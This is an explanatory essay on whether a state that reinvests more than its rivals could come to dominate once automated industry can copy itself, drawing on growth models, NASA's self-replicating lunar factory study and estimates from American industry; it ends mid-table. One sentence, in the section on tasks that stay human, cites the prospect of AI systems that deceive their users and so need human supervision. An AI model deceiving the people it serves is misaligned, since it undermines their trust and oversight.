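# Consumption versus reinvestment when industry can copy itself

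## The argument and the terms it uses

Every economy divides what it produces between consumption and the means of producing more later. Steel that goes into a kitchen cannot also go into a factory. A country that consumes less can therefore build more, and much of growth theory is about how much it gains by doing so. If machines can one day do all the work of building more machines, an economy could grow as fast as it could copy its own factories, and whatever its people consumed would slow the copying. It seems to follow that a state that consumes less and reinvests more must eventually outgrow every rival.

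In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) warn that authoritarian countries might maintain a higher saving rate than democracies, grow their industry faster, and so shift power "perhaps decisively, away from democracies". They have in mind a world in which machines can replace almost all skilled human labour, a condition no economy meets today. Parts of the argument weaken or fail if automation stops short of that.

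### Output, capital and saving

Output is everything an economy produces in a year. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), a study of how fast automated industry could expand, sorts output by use. Some goes into other goods, as steel goes into cars. Some replaces worn-out equipment, and some becomes additional equipment. Households consume most of what is left, and the rest is exported.

Capital is the stock of machines, buildings and other durable equipment used in production. Net output is what remains of output after producers cover their inputs and replace worn-out capital. The saving rate, written s, is the share of net output that goes into more productive capacity. The rest goes to consumption or arms. Arms are grouped with consumption because a tank, unlike a lathe, doesn't produce anything.

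Suppose a state owns capital worth 100. That capital yields 90 a year after the cost of inputs, and 10 of the 90 goes to replacing worn-out capital, so net output is 80. If the state puts 40 of that 80 into new factories, its saving rate is one half.

Actual saving rates are far lower. In a later essay for general readers, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder estimates that people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and that most of the remaining fifth only replaces what wears out. By that estimate, the saving rate net of wear is roughly a tenth or less.

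People do not build more factories mainly because there would be nobody to run them. A workshop with ten machinists gains a lot from its tenth lathe and very little from its eleventh. Economists call this diminishing returns. When some other input is fixed, each extra unit of capital adds less output than the one before. In a modern economy the fixed input is mostly people. Machines have grown steadily cheaper, but, as Binder puts it, "you cannot manufacture new workers". This is why a rise in saving speeds up growth only for a while in Robert Solow's standard growth model. In an AK economy, where output stays proportional to capital, the faster growth lasts. The argument about reinvestment needs an economy close to the AK case, which a self-copying industry is supposed to create.

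### The factory that builds factories

A self-copying industry is an industrial system, including its robots, computers, mines and power plants, that can make everything it needs to build a copy of itself without human labour. The idea goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, who presented his theory of automata at a symposium in Pasadena in September 1948, according to the bibliography of *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. He wanted to know what logical organisation would let a machine reproduce.

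Burks (1969), in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata*, describes the first answer to how a machine could copy itself. A machine floats on a lake among an endless supply of loose parts: switches, girders, sensors, cutting and welding tools, and artificial hands. It carries a tape that lists the parts of a machine like itself and how they connect. The machine reads the tape, picks the right parts out of the water and assembles a second machine. It then makes a copy of the tape and attaches it to the second machine, which can now do the same. The machine uses the tape twice, first as instructions and then as something to copy. This removes the old objection that a self-reproducing machine would have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain a description of that description, and so on for ever.

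*From Idea to Reality*, a history of the subject, traces von Neumann's design to his wish for machines that could perform arbitrary useful tasks as well as reproduce. Such a machine's time has to be divided between the two, and how to divide it became a practical question when engineers tried to design one.

They did so in the summer of 1980, at a NASA study in Santa Clara, California, whose proceedings Freitas and Gilbreath (1982) edited as *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*. Von Neumann's lake supplies ready-made parts, but the NASA team planned a factory that would make its own from lunar soil. A 100-ton "seed" would land on the Moon and spend a year expanding into a disc 120 metres across. It would then mine the soil, extract metals, cast parts and assemble them under a roof of solar cells. In each working year it would make 100 tons of its own components, enough for a second seed.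 The team thought the best plan would probably be to let the factory grow until it could meet demand, and only then switch it to making useful goods. They calculated that after 18 years of growth "without diversion to production", it could produce more than 4 billion tons a year, about as much as all the industry of the time.

The figure of 4 billion tons depends heavily on the assumption that every new machine immediately helps build the next one, which multiplies the factory by about 2.7 each working year. If each unit builds only its own replica, the factory doubles each year, and the team's table gives 13 million tons, nearly 300 times less. In the same table, 18 working years take 36 calendar years. Over many rounds of copying, a modest difference in the growth rate becomes an enormous difference in size. The argument about saving relies on this effect, which also magnifies the errors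 in any forecast based on it.

The engineers found a harder problem in what they called closure, a factory's ability to supply all the materials, parts, energy and instructions needed to copy itself. Freitas and Gilbreath report earlier studies of space manufacturing that reached 90 to 96 per cent closure. The rest would come from Earth as "vitamin parts": microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. The team calculated that a factory could reach 90 per cent closure by processing a few kilograms of lunar soil for each kilogram of product, but that full closure would take between ten and a thousand times as much soil.

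Earth's industry as a whole already has closure, because it includes the machines needed to make all its other machines. The NASA team described an industrialised nation as a self-replicating "organism" of humans and machines working together. This organism cannot produce workers as quickly as machines, because each new worker takes some twenty years to raise and train. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that throughout the history of mechanisation, machines took over many tasks but human labour always complemented them, and eventually limited output as machines accumulated. If robots and AI could do the remaining work, that limit would disappear.

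But a single state is in a weaker position than the world as a whole. A country that imports its chips or machine tools has a closure gap even if it needs no workers. The NASA team could not tell how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be.

### The arithmetic of compounding

Von Neumann also worked out, in a separate piece of economics, how fast an economy can expand when it feeds its output back into production. The von Neumann growth rate, r, is the fastest steady rate at which an economy can expand with given production methods if it reinvests everything. In the example above, capital of 100 gave a net output of 80 a year, so r is 0.8. If the state reinvests only the share s, its capital grows more slowly in proportion:

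growth rate = s × r

The argument simplifies by treating output as a single good that can serve equally well as bread or as lathes. It also assumes that no fixed input brings back diminishing returns.

Growth of this kind is continuous because machines that start work in spring help to build the ones that start in autumn. At a continuous rate g, output multiplies by e^(gt) over t years, where e is about 2.718. A rate of 0.8 a year therefore multiplies output by 2.2 in a year, not 1.8. The doubling time is 0.69 divided by the growth rate, which is about ten and a half months at a rate of 0.8.

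Binder applies this to two countries that start at the same size with r = 0.8, close to one of the rates Binder derives from American industrial statistics. One country saves everything and the other saves half, so the first grows at 0.8 a year and the second at 0.4. Binder notes that after two years the first has twice the production of the second. The factor is more precisely 2.2, and it keeps growing.

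| Years | Output of the full saver | Output of the half saver | Ratio | Full saver's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 69% |
| 5 | 55 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 10 | about 3,000 | 55 | 55 | 98% |

The half saver loses only in relative terms, since its output and its people's consumption both rise 55-fold in ten years.

A state that saves more can also catch up after a smaller or later start. The time this takes is the natural logarithm of the initial size ratio, divided by r times the difference in saving rates. A full saver that starts at a tenth of a half saver's size catches up in about 5.8 years. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast from the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states could lose the race to advanced AI and still win the race to industrial dominance.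 On this arithmetic they could. If the half saver automates two years earlier, it is 2.2 times as large when the full saver begins, and the full saver catches up two years after that.

These results depend heavily on the gap in saving rates. If the smaller state saves 60 per cent instead of 100, and the larger still saves 50, the smaller one needs 29 years to catch up from a tenth of the larger one's size. A lead also grows only while the gap lasts. A state that saves everything for two years and then drops to its rival's rate stays 2.2 times as large but pulls no further ahead.

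### Three meanings of domination

The table measures only a state's growing share of world output, which is the weakest sense in which a state might dominate. Davidson (2025), in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?*, examines routes by which one country could come to hold more than 99 per cent of global output. In the two-state example, the full saver passes 99 per cent after eleven and a half years.

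A state with most of the world's factories can't necessarily defeat all its rivals. It may have few weapons, and a full saver, by definition, builds none while it is saving. Its rival has also grown in the meantime. If deterring an attack takes a certain number of missiles, rather than a certain fraction of all missiles, a country with 2 per cent of the total and 55 times its old output may be quite safe.

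Domination can also mean lasting control of important resources, such as land, minerals, energy and perhaps eventually space. High output alone does not give a country this control. A small country with a lot of desert still owns that desert after its neighbour's economy has outgrown its own, unless it sells the land or loses it in a war. A state that acquired most of the resources during a brief lead could keep its position long after its growth had slowed.

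Davidson starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a "decisive strategic advantage", one large enough to enable its holder "to achieve complete world domination". Military superiority is the obvious way to get one. Davidson asks whether a country could get one through economic growth alone, without aggression or breaking international norms. That would connect the first sense of domination to the other two, but the connection needs its own argument.

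### What has to be true

Between "this state reinvests more" and "this state dominates" lie at least six premises.

- Growth stays proportional to saving. No input that the state cannot copy, whether human skill or something else, becomes scarce enough to bring diminishing returns back.
- The state is able and willing to hold consumption down, and its rivals do not match it. Binder expects countries and companies that control the machines to reinvest most of their output in order to stay competitive. If so, growth will be fast, but the argument for domination suffers, since states that all save at the same high rate keep their relative sizes.
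- The gains stay its own. If foreigners can buy the new factories, or lend the money to build them, part of the growth inside a state's borders belongs to somebody else.
- Nobody attacks first. A rival that can read the table has a reason to act while the ratio is still 2 and not 55. Davidson deliberately sets this possibility aside in order to study the economics.
- No resource ceiling binds before the lead becomes decisive. A resource ceiling is the largest size an economy can reach on the land, materials, energy and heat disposal open to it. Freitas and Gilbreath noted of their lunar factory that exponential growth cannot go on indefinitely in a finite environment, and the full saver in the table is 3,000 times its original size after ten years.
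- Followers do not catch up. The example gives both states the same r. A state that builds more may also learn to build better, which would raise its r and widen the gap, but only until its rivals obtained the same methods by trade, copying, hiring, spying or theft. The general name for that spread is diffusion.

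## When higher saving raises growth and when it does not

Extra saving raises growth permanently in the two-country example but only temporarily in Solow's model, because the two make different assumptions about how much another machine adds to output when there are already many.

### Diminishing returns

Solow's model, which he published in 1956, has two inputs: capital, K, and effective labour, E. Effective labour is the number of workers multiplied by how much the technology of the day lets each one do. A common version sets net output at

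Y = K^(1/3) × E^(2/3)

The exponent of one third is the capital share, the part of income that goes to the owners of capital. It also means that 1 per cent more capital raises output by a third of a per cent. Doubling both inputs doubles output, but doubling capital alone raises it by only 26 per cent.

The state adds sY to its capital each year, so capital grows at the rate sY/K. Effective labour grows at a steady rate n, regardless of the saving rate. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, put the growth of labour-augmenting technology in developed countries at about 2 per cent a year since the Industrial Revolution. If capital grows faster than effective labour, each new machine adds less output than the one before, so Y/K falls and capital growth slows. If capital grows more slowly than effective labour, Y/K rises and capital growth speeds up. The economy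 settles where the two rates match, at sY/K = n, or K/Y = s/n.

Cubing the production formula and dividing by YE² gives (Y/E)² = K/Y. In the steady state, therefore,

Y/E = √(s/n)

Suppose a country doubles its saving rate from 20 to 40 per cent. Output per worker ends up higher by a factor of √2, or about 41 per cent, and then grows at the same rate as before. With n at 2 per cent, output growth jumps to about 2.7 per cent at the moment of the change and sinks back over the following decades. Consumption drops by a quarter at once and ends up only 6 per cent above its old path. (Under the "golden rule" of growth theory, saving above the capital share, here one third, lowers even long-run consumption.)

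In Solow's model, a state can gain only a limited advantage over its rivals by saving more. A state that saved everything would end up 1.41 times as large as an otherwise identical state that saved half, and 2.24 times as large as one that saved a fifth. In the earlier table, by contrast, the full saver was 55 times as large as the half saver after ten years.

### Constant returns

The earlier table describes an AK economy, in which net output is Y = rK. The state adds sY, or srK, to its capital each year, so capital and output both grow at the rate s × r, however large the economy gets.

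Trammell and Korinek write the same process as K' = sAK − dK. Here K is capital, K' is its yearly increase, d is the share of capital that wears out each year, and A is "how many machines a machine can build per year". Their s is saving as a share of output before wear is subtracted. In the example of capital worth 100 that yields 90 and loses 10 to wear, a state has to save 11 per cent of that output just to keep its capital from shrinking. The s in s × r is a share of output after wear is subtracted, so any positive saving rate makes capital grow.

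In *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), Samuel Hammond objects that the AK model stands on a "knife edge". If the exponent on capital is even slightly below 1, diminishing returns eventually set in and growth fades. This is right about the very long run, but how long growth takes to fade matters a great deal. The next table compares the full saver with the half saver after ten years for three values of the exponent. Both states start with output of 1 and a net yield of 0.8 on their capital, and the fixed input doesn't grow.

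| Exponent on capital | Output of the full saver | Output of the half saver | Ratio after ten years | Ratio in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 0.95 | about 600 | 32 | 19 | about 520,000 |
| 1 | about 3,000 | 55 | 55 | no limit |

The exponent of 0.95 comes from Trammell and Korinek, who let machines replace all labour while land and other natural resources keep a 5 per cent share of income. This is still Solow's model, with land in place of labour, so saving has no effect on the long-run growth rate. But after a decade the full saver is 19 times as large as its rival. The argument about reinvestment therefore requires only that returns to capital stay close to constant for as long as the race lasts.

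### Increasing returns

Growth can also speed up as an economy gets larger. The usual reason is research: a larger economy can afford more of it, better methods raise r, and a higher r makes the economy larger still. The simplest equation for this makes the growth rate proportional to output:

Y' = s k Y²

Y' is the yearly increase in output and k is a constant. Dividing by Y² and adding up over time from a starting output Y₀ gives 1/Y₀ − 1/Y = skt, or

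Y = Y₀ / (1 − s k Y₀ t)

The denominator reaches zero at time 1/(s k Y₀), when output formally becomes infinite. A real economy would run out of some resource first, but the date is still useful for comparing two economies. If the full saver starts out growing at a rate of 0.8 a year, the date is 15 months away, compared with 30 months for a half saver of the same initial size.

Saving and starting size appear in the formula only as a product, so doubling the saving rate has the same effect as doubling the starting size. In the AK model, an economy that saves all its output and starts at a tenth the size of one that saves half catches up in 5.8 years. Under this formula it never catches up, because the larger economy grows five times as fast from the first day and its lead widens until the formula breaks down.

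Saving rate and starting size trade off one for one because output is squared in the growth equation. If output is instead raised to the power 1 + φ, the blow-up time is 1/(φ s k Y₀^φ), and starting size matters less when φ is small. The full saver at a tenth of its rival's size wins if φ is below about 0.3. The advantage therefore goes to whoever saves more when returns are constant or mildly increasing, and to whoever is ahead when they increase strongly.

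Whether returns would increase at all is disputed. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* argues that they would by default. In standard models of research-driven growth, doubling every input more than doubles output, because some of the inputs go into finding better methods. People can accumulate every major input at will except labour, and automation would remove that exception. Hammond's essay for the Foundation for American Innovation replies with a finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that American research productivity halves every 13 years. Epoch AI's researchers already allow for this decline and still get acceleration. Hammond also argues that the return to research was measured in a world where researchers are scarce, and might fall towards zero if there were vast numbers of artificial ones, though nobody has data on that. The argument about saving doesn't need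 increasing returns, however, and in some respects it is stronger without them.

### How easily capital replaces labour

An economy moves from Solow's case to the AK case when machines can stand in for whatever input was fixed. Economists measure how close an economy is to the AK case with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If machines become 1 per cent cheaper relative to workers and firms respond by using 0.5 per cent more machines per worker, the elasticity is 0.5. Capital and labour are called "gross complements" when σ is below one, because a shortage of one limits what the other can do, and "gross substitutes" when σ is above one.

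The standard formula is

Y = [a K^ρ + (1 − a) E^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where a is capital's share of income at the starting point. The Solow formula above is the borderline case of σ = 1. Now hold labour fixed and let capital grow without limit. If σ is below one, output approaches a ceiling. With a starting capital share of one third, an infinite number of machines would raise output by 19 per cent at an elasticity of 0.3 and by 50 per cent at 0.5. At 0.7 they would multiply it by 2.6, and at 0.9 by 38.

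If σ is above one, there is no ceiling, and output per unit of capital falls only to a floor. The economy then behaves like an AK economy whose r is that floor. An elasticity just above one is not enough for fast growth, because the floor is low. Output per unit of capital settles at 1/243 of its starting level when σ is 1.25, and at 1/9 when σ is 2. The next machine adds as much as the first only with perfect substitution, when a machine can do anything a worker can.

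Most estimates of the elasticity are well below one. In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, but it fell to 0.3 when they corrected for publication bias and two methodological weaknesses. An earlier version (2019) attributes at least half of the drop to publication bias. In the formula above, lowering the elasticity from 0.9 to 0.3 reduces a 38-fold gain from unlimited capital to a gain of a fifth.

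In *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, Oberfield and Raval (2021) estimated the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor using data from individual American factories. They counted both the substitution inside each plant and the shift of business between plants that use more machinery and plants that use less, and found an elasticity of 0.5 to 0.7 for manufacturing as a whole. Economists who studied why Soviet growth slowed despite heavy investment also suspected a low elasticity.

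The direction of past innovation fits these estimates. Trammell points out in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that inventors have mostly tried to save labour. If labour were not the bottleneck, they would gain more by improving machines. With a thousand robots and a hundred workers who each do the same work as a robot, making the robots 1 per cent more efficient is worth ten times as much as doing the same for the workers. Trammell adds that if capital could already replace labour freely, each advance in technology would have permanently raised the growth rate, but growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady for centuries.

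Thomas Piketty, the best-known dissenter, argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* that capital substitutes for labour well enough that accumulation raises capital's share of income. Rognlie (2016) found little support for this in large developed economies. Much of the rise in capital's net share came from housing, where land had become scarcer and rents had risen. The share therefore rose partly because some kinds of capital were scarce, whereas Piketty's account requires it to rise because capital became more abundant.

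All this evidence concerns equipment that needs people to run it. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a model of labour markets in developing countries, notes that estimates such as Oberfield and Raval's apply to traditional capital and not specifically to AI. A low elasticity between lathes and machinists is weak evidence about the elasticity between machinists and a robot that can do their job. It does, however, imply that no past economy can serve as a test of the AK case.

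### When machines can do all the work

Rising wages can lead to full automation without a sudden fall in the price of robots. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which capital can serve either as equipment for workers or as robots that do the workers' jobs. At first wages are low and nobody builds the robots. As technology improves and equipment accumulates, wages rise, while the cost of a robot stays the same. If equipment has an exponent of one third in the production function, robots become worth building once equipment per worker exceeds half the cost of a robot. If replacing one worker took a machine worth $1 million, the switch would come at $500,000 of equipment per worker. From then on, extra capital can always go into robots that do workers' jobs, so returns to capital stop diminishing. The model assumes that a machine able to do all human work exists at some price, which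 sceptics doubt.

*Growth Automation and the Log Run Share* (2021) requires automation to be profitable for firms as well as technically possible. Its "self-replication condition" applies to the production of robot services themselves. If robots could do everything except make robots cheaply, human labour would still determine the rate of growth.

Trammell and Korinek show that capital can compound even if machines replace labour only in making capital goods. If people still staffed every restaurant and school, consumption would grow more slowly than the stock of machines. A state that wanted industrial power could build much of it without automating nursing or teaching.

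Phil Trammell has proposed measuring how near an economy is to this point by the "network-adjusted capital share" of its goods. This is the fraction of a good's price that ultimately goes to capital rather than labour, counting every supplier down the chain. Cars from a plant with hardly any workers can have a low share if people mined the ore and built the welding robots. At 100 per cent, machines would make the good, the machines that make it, and so on through the whole supply chain.

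Trammell told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2026 that the share for American computers and electronics was stable at around 50 per cent. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* showed it flat or slightly falling in July 2026. The highest share in any sector was also flat, and below its peak from earlier in the century. Capital's share of income in the whole economy was still rising, but Rognlie's work on housing shows that this can happen for reasons unrelated to automation.

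By this measure, self-copying industry has not begun. But the measure probably lags, because it records what firms have already bought. Robots that could do all factory work would not show up in it until factories had installed many of them.

### Paying for the transition and learning the tasks

An economy that can in principle run without workers may still need their savings to get there. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, study this problem. Their economy has physical capital, human labour and "artificial labour", meaning AI and robots that do workers' tasks but that investors can own and multiply. The owners of each input save a fixed fraction of their income. Automation takes income away from workers, and so eats into one of the sources of money that pays for more automation. "Breakaway" is the point at which this no longer matters:

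saving from capital income + saving from artificial labour's income ≥ the investment needed to keep automation going

One of the paper's main results is that automation can bring breakaway closer even while it lowers output, because it shifts income to people whose saving pays for more automation. In an invented example, total income is 100 and the owners of machines receive 50, of which they save 40 per cent, or 20. If the automation programme needs 25 a year, workers' savings must supply the other 5. A further round of inefficient automation then lowers total income to 96 but raises the owners' income to 70. At the same saving rate they save 28, so if the programme now needs 27, it no longer depends on workers' savings.

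In a contest between states, the national saving rate is therefore partly a result of automation, not only a policy that a government picks beforehand. A government that can tax or borrow could cover the shortfall of 5 itself, so the ability to force saving might matter most before breakaway. However, the model holds each group's saving habits fixed. It also assumes that artificial and human labour are gross substitutes, a property that past capital has lacked, and derives its financial results from that assumption.

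In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) try to explain how machines would acquire that property. In their model, output combines many tasks, and a machine can fully replace a worker in any task if it is productive enough. Doing a task produces data about it as a by-product, and machines become more productive at the task as those data accumulate. Each extra batch of data helps less than the one before, and η describes how these returns diminish.

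When capital and labour are fixed and data from one task do not help with any other, whether machines eventually take over every task depends on how easily tasks can replace one another. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is at most 1/η, they do. If it is higher, the economy may concentrate its capital on a few tasks that machines already do well, gather little data on the rest, and leave those to people indefinitely. Complementarity usually holds growth back, but here it helps, because an economy that cannot do without a task has to keep doing it and so keeps gathering the data that will automate it. If data about some tasks also help with others, and a chain of such links connects every task to every other, full automation follows whatever the elasticity.

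The share of tasks that people do shrinks slowly, as a power law in time. If the share were inversely proportional to time, going from 10 per cent to 5 would take as long as the entire fall to 10 per cent. Machines could do these last tasks, but people keep them because they are cheaper at the current price of machines. When Farboodi and colleagues let capital accumulate, growth explodes in finite time, even with strongly complementary tasks and steeply diminishing returns to data. In such an economy, reinvestment would both add machines and shorten the time until they take over the remaining work.

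### The tasks that stay human

When some activities become much more productive and others don't, workers and spending move towards the ones that lag behind. This is the Baumol effect, and it explains why televisions have become cheap while child care has become expensive. Hammond applies it to explosive growth, arguing that if automation is nearly complete but people must still do a few essential tasks, those tasks hold back the whole economy, however fast the rest improves.

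*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) fits a model of automation and growth to American data since 1950. The model treats tasks as "weak links", meaning that the economy needs all of them, so even infinite output of some tasks leaves total output finite. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs, and that most productivity growth came from shifting more tasks to machines. Had that shift stopped in 1950, the private business sector would have lost 87 per cent of its productivity growth up to 2023. The least certain input is the list of tasks automated each year, which they obtained by querying an AI research tool, a step they call "heroic".

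If automation follows its historical pattern, the model projects growth of only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, the model projects that incomes become infinite around 2060. Even then, growth does not explode until machines have taken over the last tasks that limit output.

Binder answers the bottleneck objection with arithmetic. If machines do 19 of every 20 tasks, the workers they free can all move to the one that people must still do. That task then has 20 times as many workers, so production can grow 20-fold before labour runs short. Binder expects that somebody will probably have automated the remaining task by then.

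The arithmetic is correct but slightly conservative, because it assumes that tasks must combine in fixed proportions, as wheels and axles do. If producers can partly substitute other tasks for the human one, the ceiling is higher. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, it would be 400-fold, although growth would slow well before reaching it.

But a ceiling of 20 times original output makes the full saver's lead over the half saver temporary. If the two countries have equal populations, fixed proportions and r = 0.8, the full saver reaches the ceiling after 3.7 years and stops growing. It is then 4.5 times as large as the half saver, which keeps growing and reaches the same ceiling 7.5 years after the start. If people must do a quarter of all tasks, output can only grow fourfold, and the lead never exceeds a factor of 2. Epoch AI, whose review is sympathetic to explosive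 growth, accepts that tasks which resist automation on this scale could prevent it if they were strongly complementary to the rest.

A temporary lead of 4.5 to 1 might still be enough to win a war. To make the lead permanent, the leader has to automate the last tasks before its rival catches up. Binder's reply is weakest here because it relies on a forecast that somebody will have found a way by then, and the models of Farboodi and colleagues and of Jones and Tonetti both give reasons to expect the last tasks to take the longest. In the forecast's favour, an economy 20 times as large could put far more machines and researchers on the problem.

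The reply also assumes that the freed workers can do the remaining work. Delivery drivers cannot replace the engineers who keep a chip factory running, at least not within 3.7 years. If only the people already doing the last task can do it, output cannot rise until others have trained for it. The last tasks to be automated may well be ones that few people can do.

Whether higher saving raises growth also depends on which tasks still need people. Binder is right that babysitting and singing can stay human without slowing a steelworks. The dangerous bottlenecks are human tasks in the process of using machines to make more machines. Epoch AI gives the plausible example that people may have to supervise AI systems that make mistakes or deceive their users, and every factory would need this supervision. Hammond worries about a separate problem, that profits would collapse if an economy kept building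 factories without enough consumers, but a government that wants the factories for their own sake can be the customer.

Such a bottleneck would also make population matter again. Binder suggests that a small state with autonomous industry could outproduce a far more populous one that lacked it. But if both have the same almost-complete automation, the ceiling on each state's output is proportional to the number of people available for the remaining tasks. A country of 100 million that saved half its output would eventually have an economy ten times as large as that of a country of 10 million that saved everything, although the smaller country would reach its ceiling first.

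## How fast an industry can copy itself

If machines can do every task, an economy grows at s × r, where s is the share of output it reinvests and r is its growth rate when it reinvests everything. The lower r is, the longer a state that reinvests more takes to build a given lead. At an r of 0.8 per year, a state that reinvests everything takes ten years to gain a 55-fold lead over one that reinvests half, but it would take a century at 0.08.

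Von Neumann worked out how to calculate such a rate in a 1937 paper in German, published in English in 1945 as *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*. Economists can now apply the method to official statistics on what each industry buys and owns.

### Von Neumann's expanding economy

The model describes an economy as a list of processes and a list of goods. Each process uses fixed amounts of some goods at the start of the year and produces fixed amounts of others at the end, and it can run at any scale. QuantEcon's online lecture *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)* puts the inputs in a matrix A and the outputs in a matrix B, both with a row for each process and a column for each good.

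An example economy has two goods, machines and energy, and two processes. The energy is fuel that can be stored from one year to the next.

| Process | A: machines in | A: energy in | B: machines out | B: energy out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine works | 10 | 10 | 18 | 0 |
| Energy plant | 10 | 0 | 9 | 30 |

One machine in ten wears out each year, and the survivors count as output. The machine works therefore ends the year with 9 old machines and 9 new ones. Labour does not appear, because machines do all the work. In the full model, each kind of labour is a good like any other, with its own production process, as Hamburger, Thompson and Weil (1966) point out in *Computation of Expansion Rates for the Generalized von Neumann Model*. This suits an economy that builds robots but poorly describes one that has to raise and train its workers.

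Suppose the economy starts with 30 machines and 20 units of energy. It puts 20 machines into machine works and 10 into energy plants, uses up all its energy, and ends the year with 45 machines and 30 units of energy. Both stocks have grown by half, so it can repeat this next year at one and a half times the scale. Growth in which every good increases by the same factor is called balanced growth.

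No other split can keep up a faster pace. With 25 machines in the machine works, the economy would use 25 units of energy and make only 15. With 15 machines there, it would have energy to spare, but its stock of machines would grow by only 35 per cent. To find the best split directly, let ρ be the number of machines in energy plants for each one in the machine works, and let α be the growth factor. Then

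machines: 1.8 + 0.9ρ = α(1 + ρ)

energy: 3ρ = α

Substituting the second equation into the first gives 3ρ² + 2.1ρ = 1.8, so ρ = 0.5 and α = 1.5. An economy's expansion factor is the largest factor by which it can multiply all its goods at once. Here it is 1.5, with a product mix of three machines to two units of energy. The continuous growth rate r is 0.41 a year, so the economy doubles every 1.7 years.

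The model also has prices. If a machine costs 5 and a unit of energy costs 1, the machine works spends 60 on inputs and ends the year with goods worth 90. The energy plant spends 50 and ends with machines worth 45 and energy worth 30, or 75 in all. Both get back 1.5 times what they spent. The interest factor, β, is the lowest number for which some set of prices keeps every process's return at or below β. It equals the expansion factor here, and von Neumann showed that the two are always equal in his model.

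To see why, let V be the total value of the economy's inputs. Every good comes out at least α times as plentiful, so output is worth at least αV. No process returns more than β times the value of its inputs, so output is worth at most βV. As long as V is above zero, β cannot be smaller than α. The other half of the proof uses mathematical duality, which implies that if no combination of processes can expand every good faster than α, then there are prices at which no process returns more than α. So β cannot be larger than α.

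In the example, then, the interest rate is 50 per cent a year. Any delay therefore means a large loss of growth, and an owner who leaves a machine idle for a year forgoes half a machine.

The two factors can differ if part of the economy is self-sufficient. Hamburger and colleagues describe a "rabbit rate". If rabbits can multiply without help from any other industry, and do so faster than anything else, the largest expansion factor is the growth factor of rabbits alone. Every estimate of r for real industry is somewhat like this, because the fastest-growing core of an economy makes steel, machinery and buildings, and does not need restaurants. A state that expanded at r would have vast numbers of machine tools before it had much of anything else.

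### The turnpike theorem

Under the turnpike theorem, a planner with a distant goal should first shift the economy to its fastest-growing mix of goods, keep it there for most of the time, and turn to the goods the planner ultimately wants only near the end. This can mean building machine tools early on, even though nobody wants them for their own sake. Similarly, a driver on a long journey goes out of the way to reach a motorway and leaves it only near the destination. Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow conjectured the theorem in 1958, and Roy Radner, Lionel McKenzie and Michio Morishima later proved versions of it.

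Suppose the planner in the two-good economy wants as much energy as possible in year ten. If all 30 machines go into energy plants from the start, they wear out without being replaced, and the survivors make 35 units in year ten. If the economy keeps to the fast-growing balanced mix for nine years and then switches every machine to energy, it makes about 3,460 units. Adjusting the mix in the two years before the switch adds at least another tenth. But the planner has no reason to leave the balanced mix much earlier than that, whether the target year is ten or fifty years away.

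NASA's plan to let the lunar factory grow before it made anything useful fits the turnpike theorem. The theorem also implies that the goal hardly affects the early years. A state that wants tanks in twenty years and a state that wants houses should both begin with machinery and metals, so an outside observer would have trouble telling them apart at first.

This means the sacrifice in the argument about thrift is temporary, but a state that cares only about consumption in the distant future would still consume very little now.

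### Estimates from American industry

Hamburger and colleagues were among the first to apply the model to real data. Many economists at the time worried that the Soviet economy might be growing faster than the American one, and Hamburger and colleagues wanted to measure how fast an economy could grow, rather than how fast it had grown. They used American input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, and grouped the economy into nine industries. They estimated an expansion factor of 1.92 for 1919, 2.39 for 1939 and 2.22 for 1947, which would mean that the economy could roughly double every year.

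They called these results unreasonably high and attributed them to what the tables left out. The tables counted the steel that a carmaker bought during the year but not the presses it already owned, and they treated labour as an input that did not have to be produced. These omissions made industries appear to need hardly any capital, and so to be able to copy themselves very fast.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* supplies what those tables lacked. It combines the 2017 American input-output tables, which divide the economy into 398 sectors, with official figures on the equipment and buildings each sector owns and how quickly they wear out. For every sector,

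output = inputs used up + replacement of worn-out capital + growth rate × capital needed

Assuming nobody consumes anything, the calculation gives the largest growth rate at which all 398 equations can hold at once. Production methods stay as they were in 2017, except that machines do the work of people.

A robot with a $30,000 body that works around the clock at $30 an hour does about $260,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in six weeks. For cognitive work, if 10¹⁵ operations a second can match a human brain, as one estimate suggests, a $425,000 server (with its share of the building, cooling and power supply) replaces about 130 workers. It would pay for itself in about three weeks at the same wage, though *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives one week.

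The next table shows the annual growth rate, r, as each cost is added. "Emergency use" means that every plant runs day and night, as in a wartime mobilisation, but still stops for maintenance and tool changes. "Round the clock" means that plants never stop.

| | Plants used as now | Emergency use | Round the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing priced in | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
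| Costlier minerals and energy as well | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction lags as well | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |

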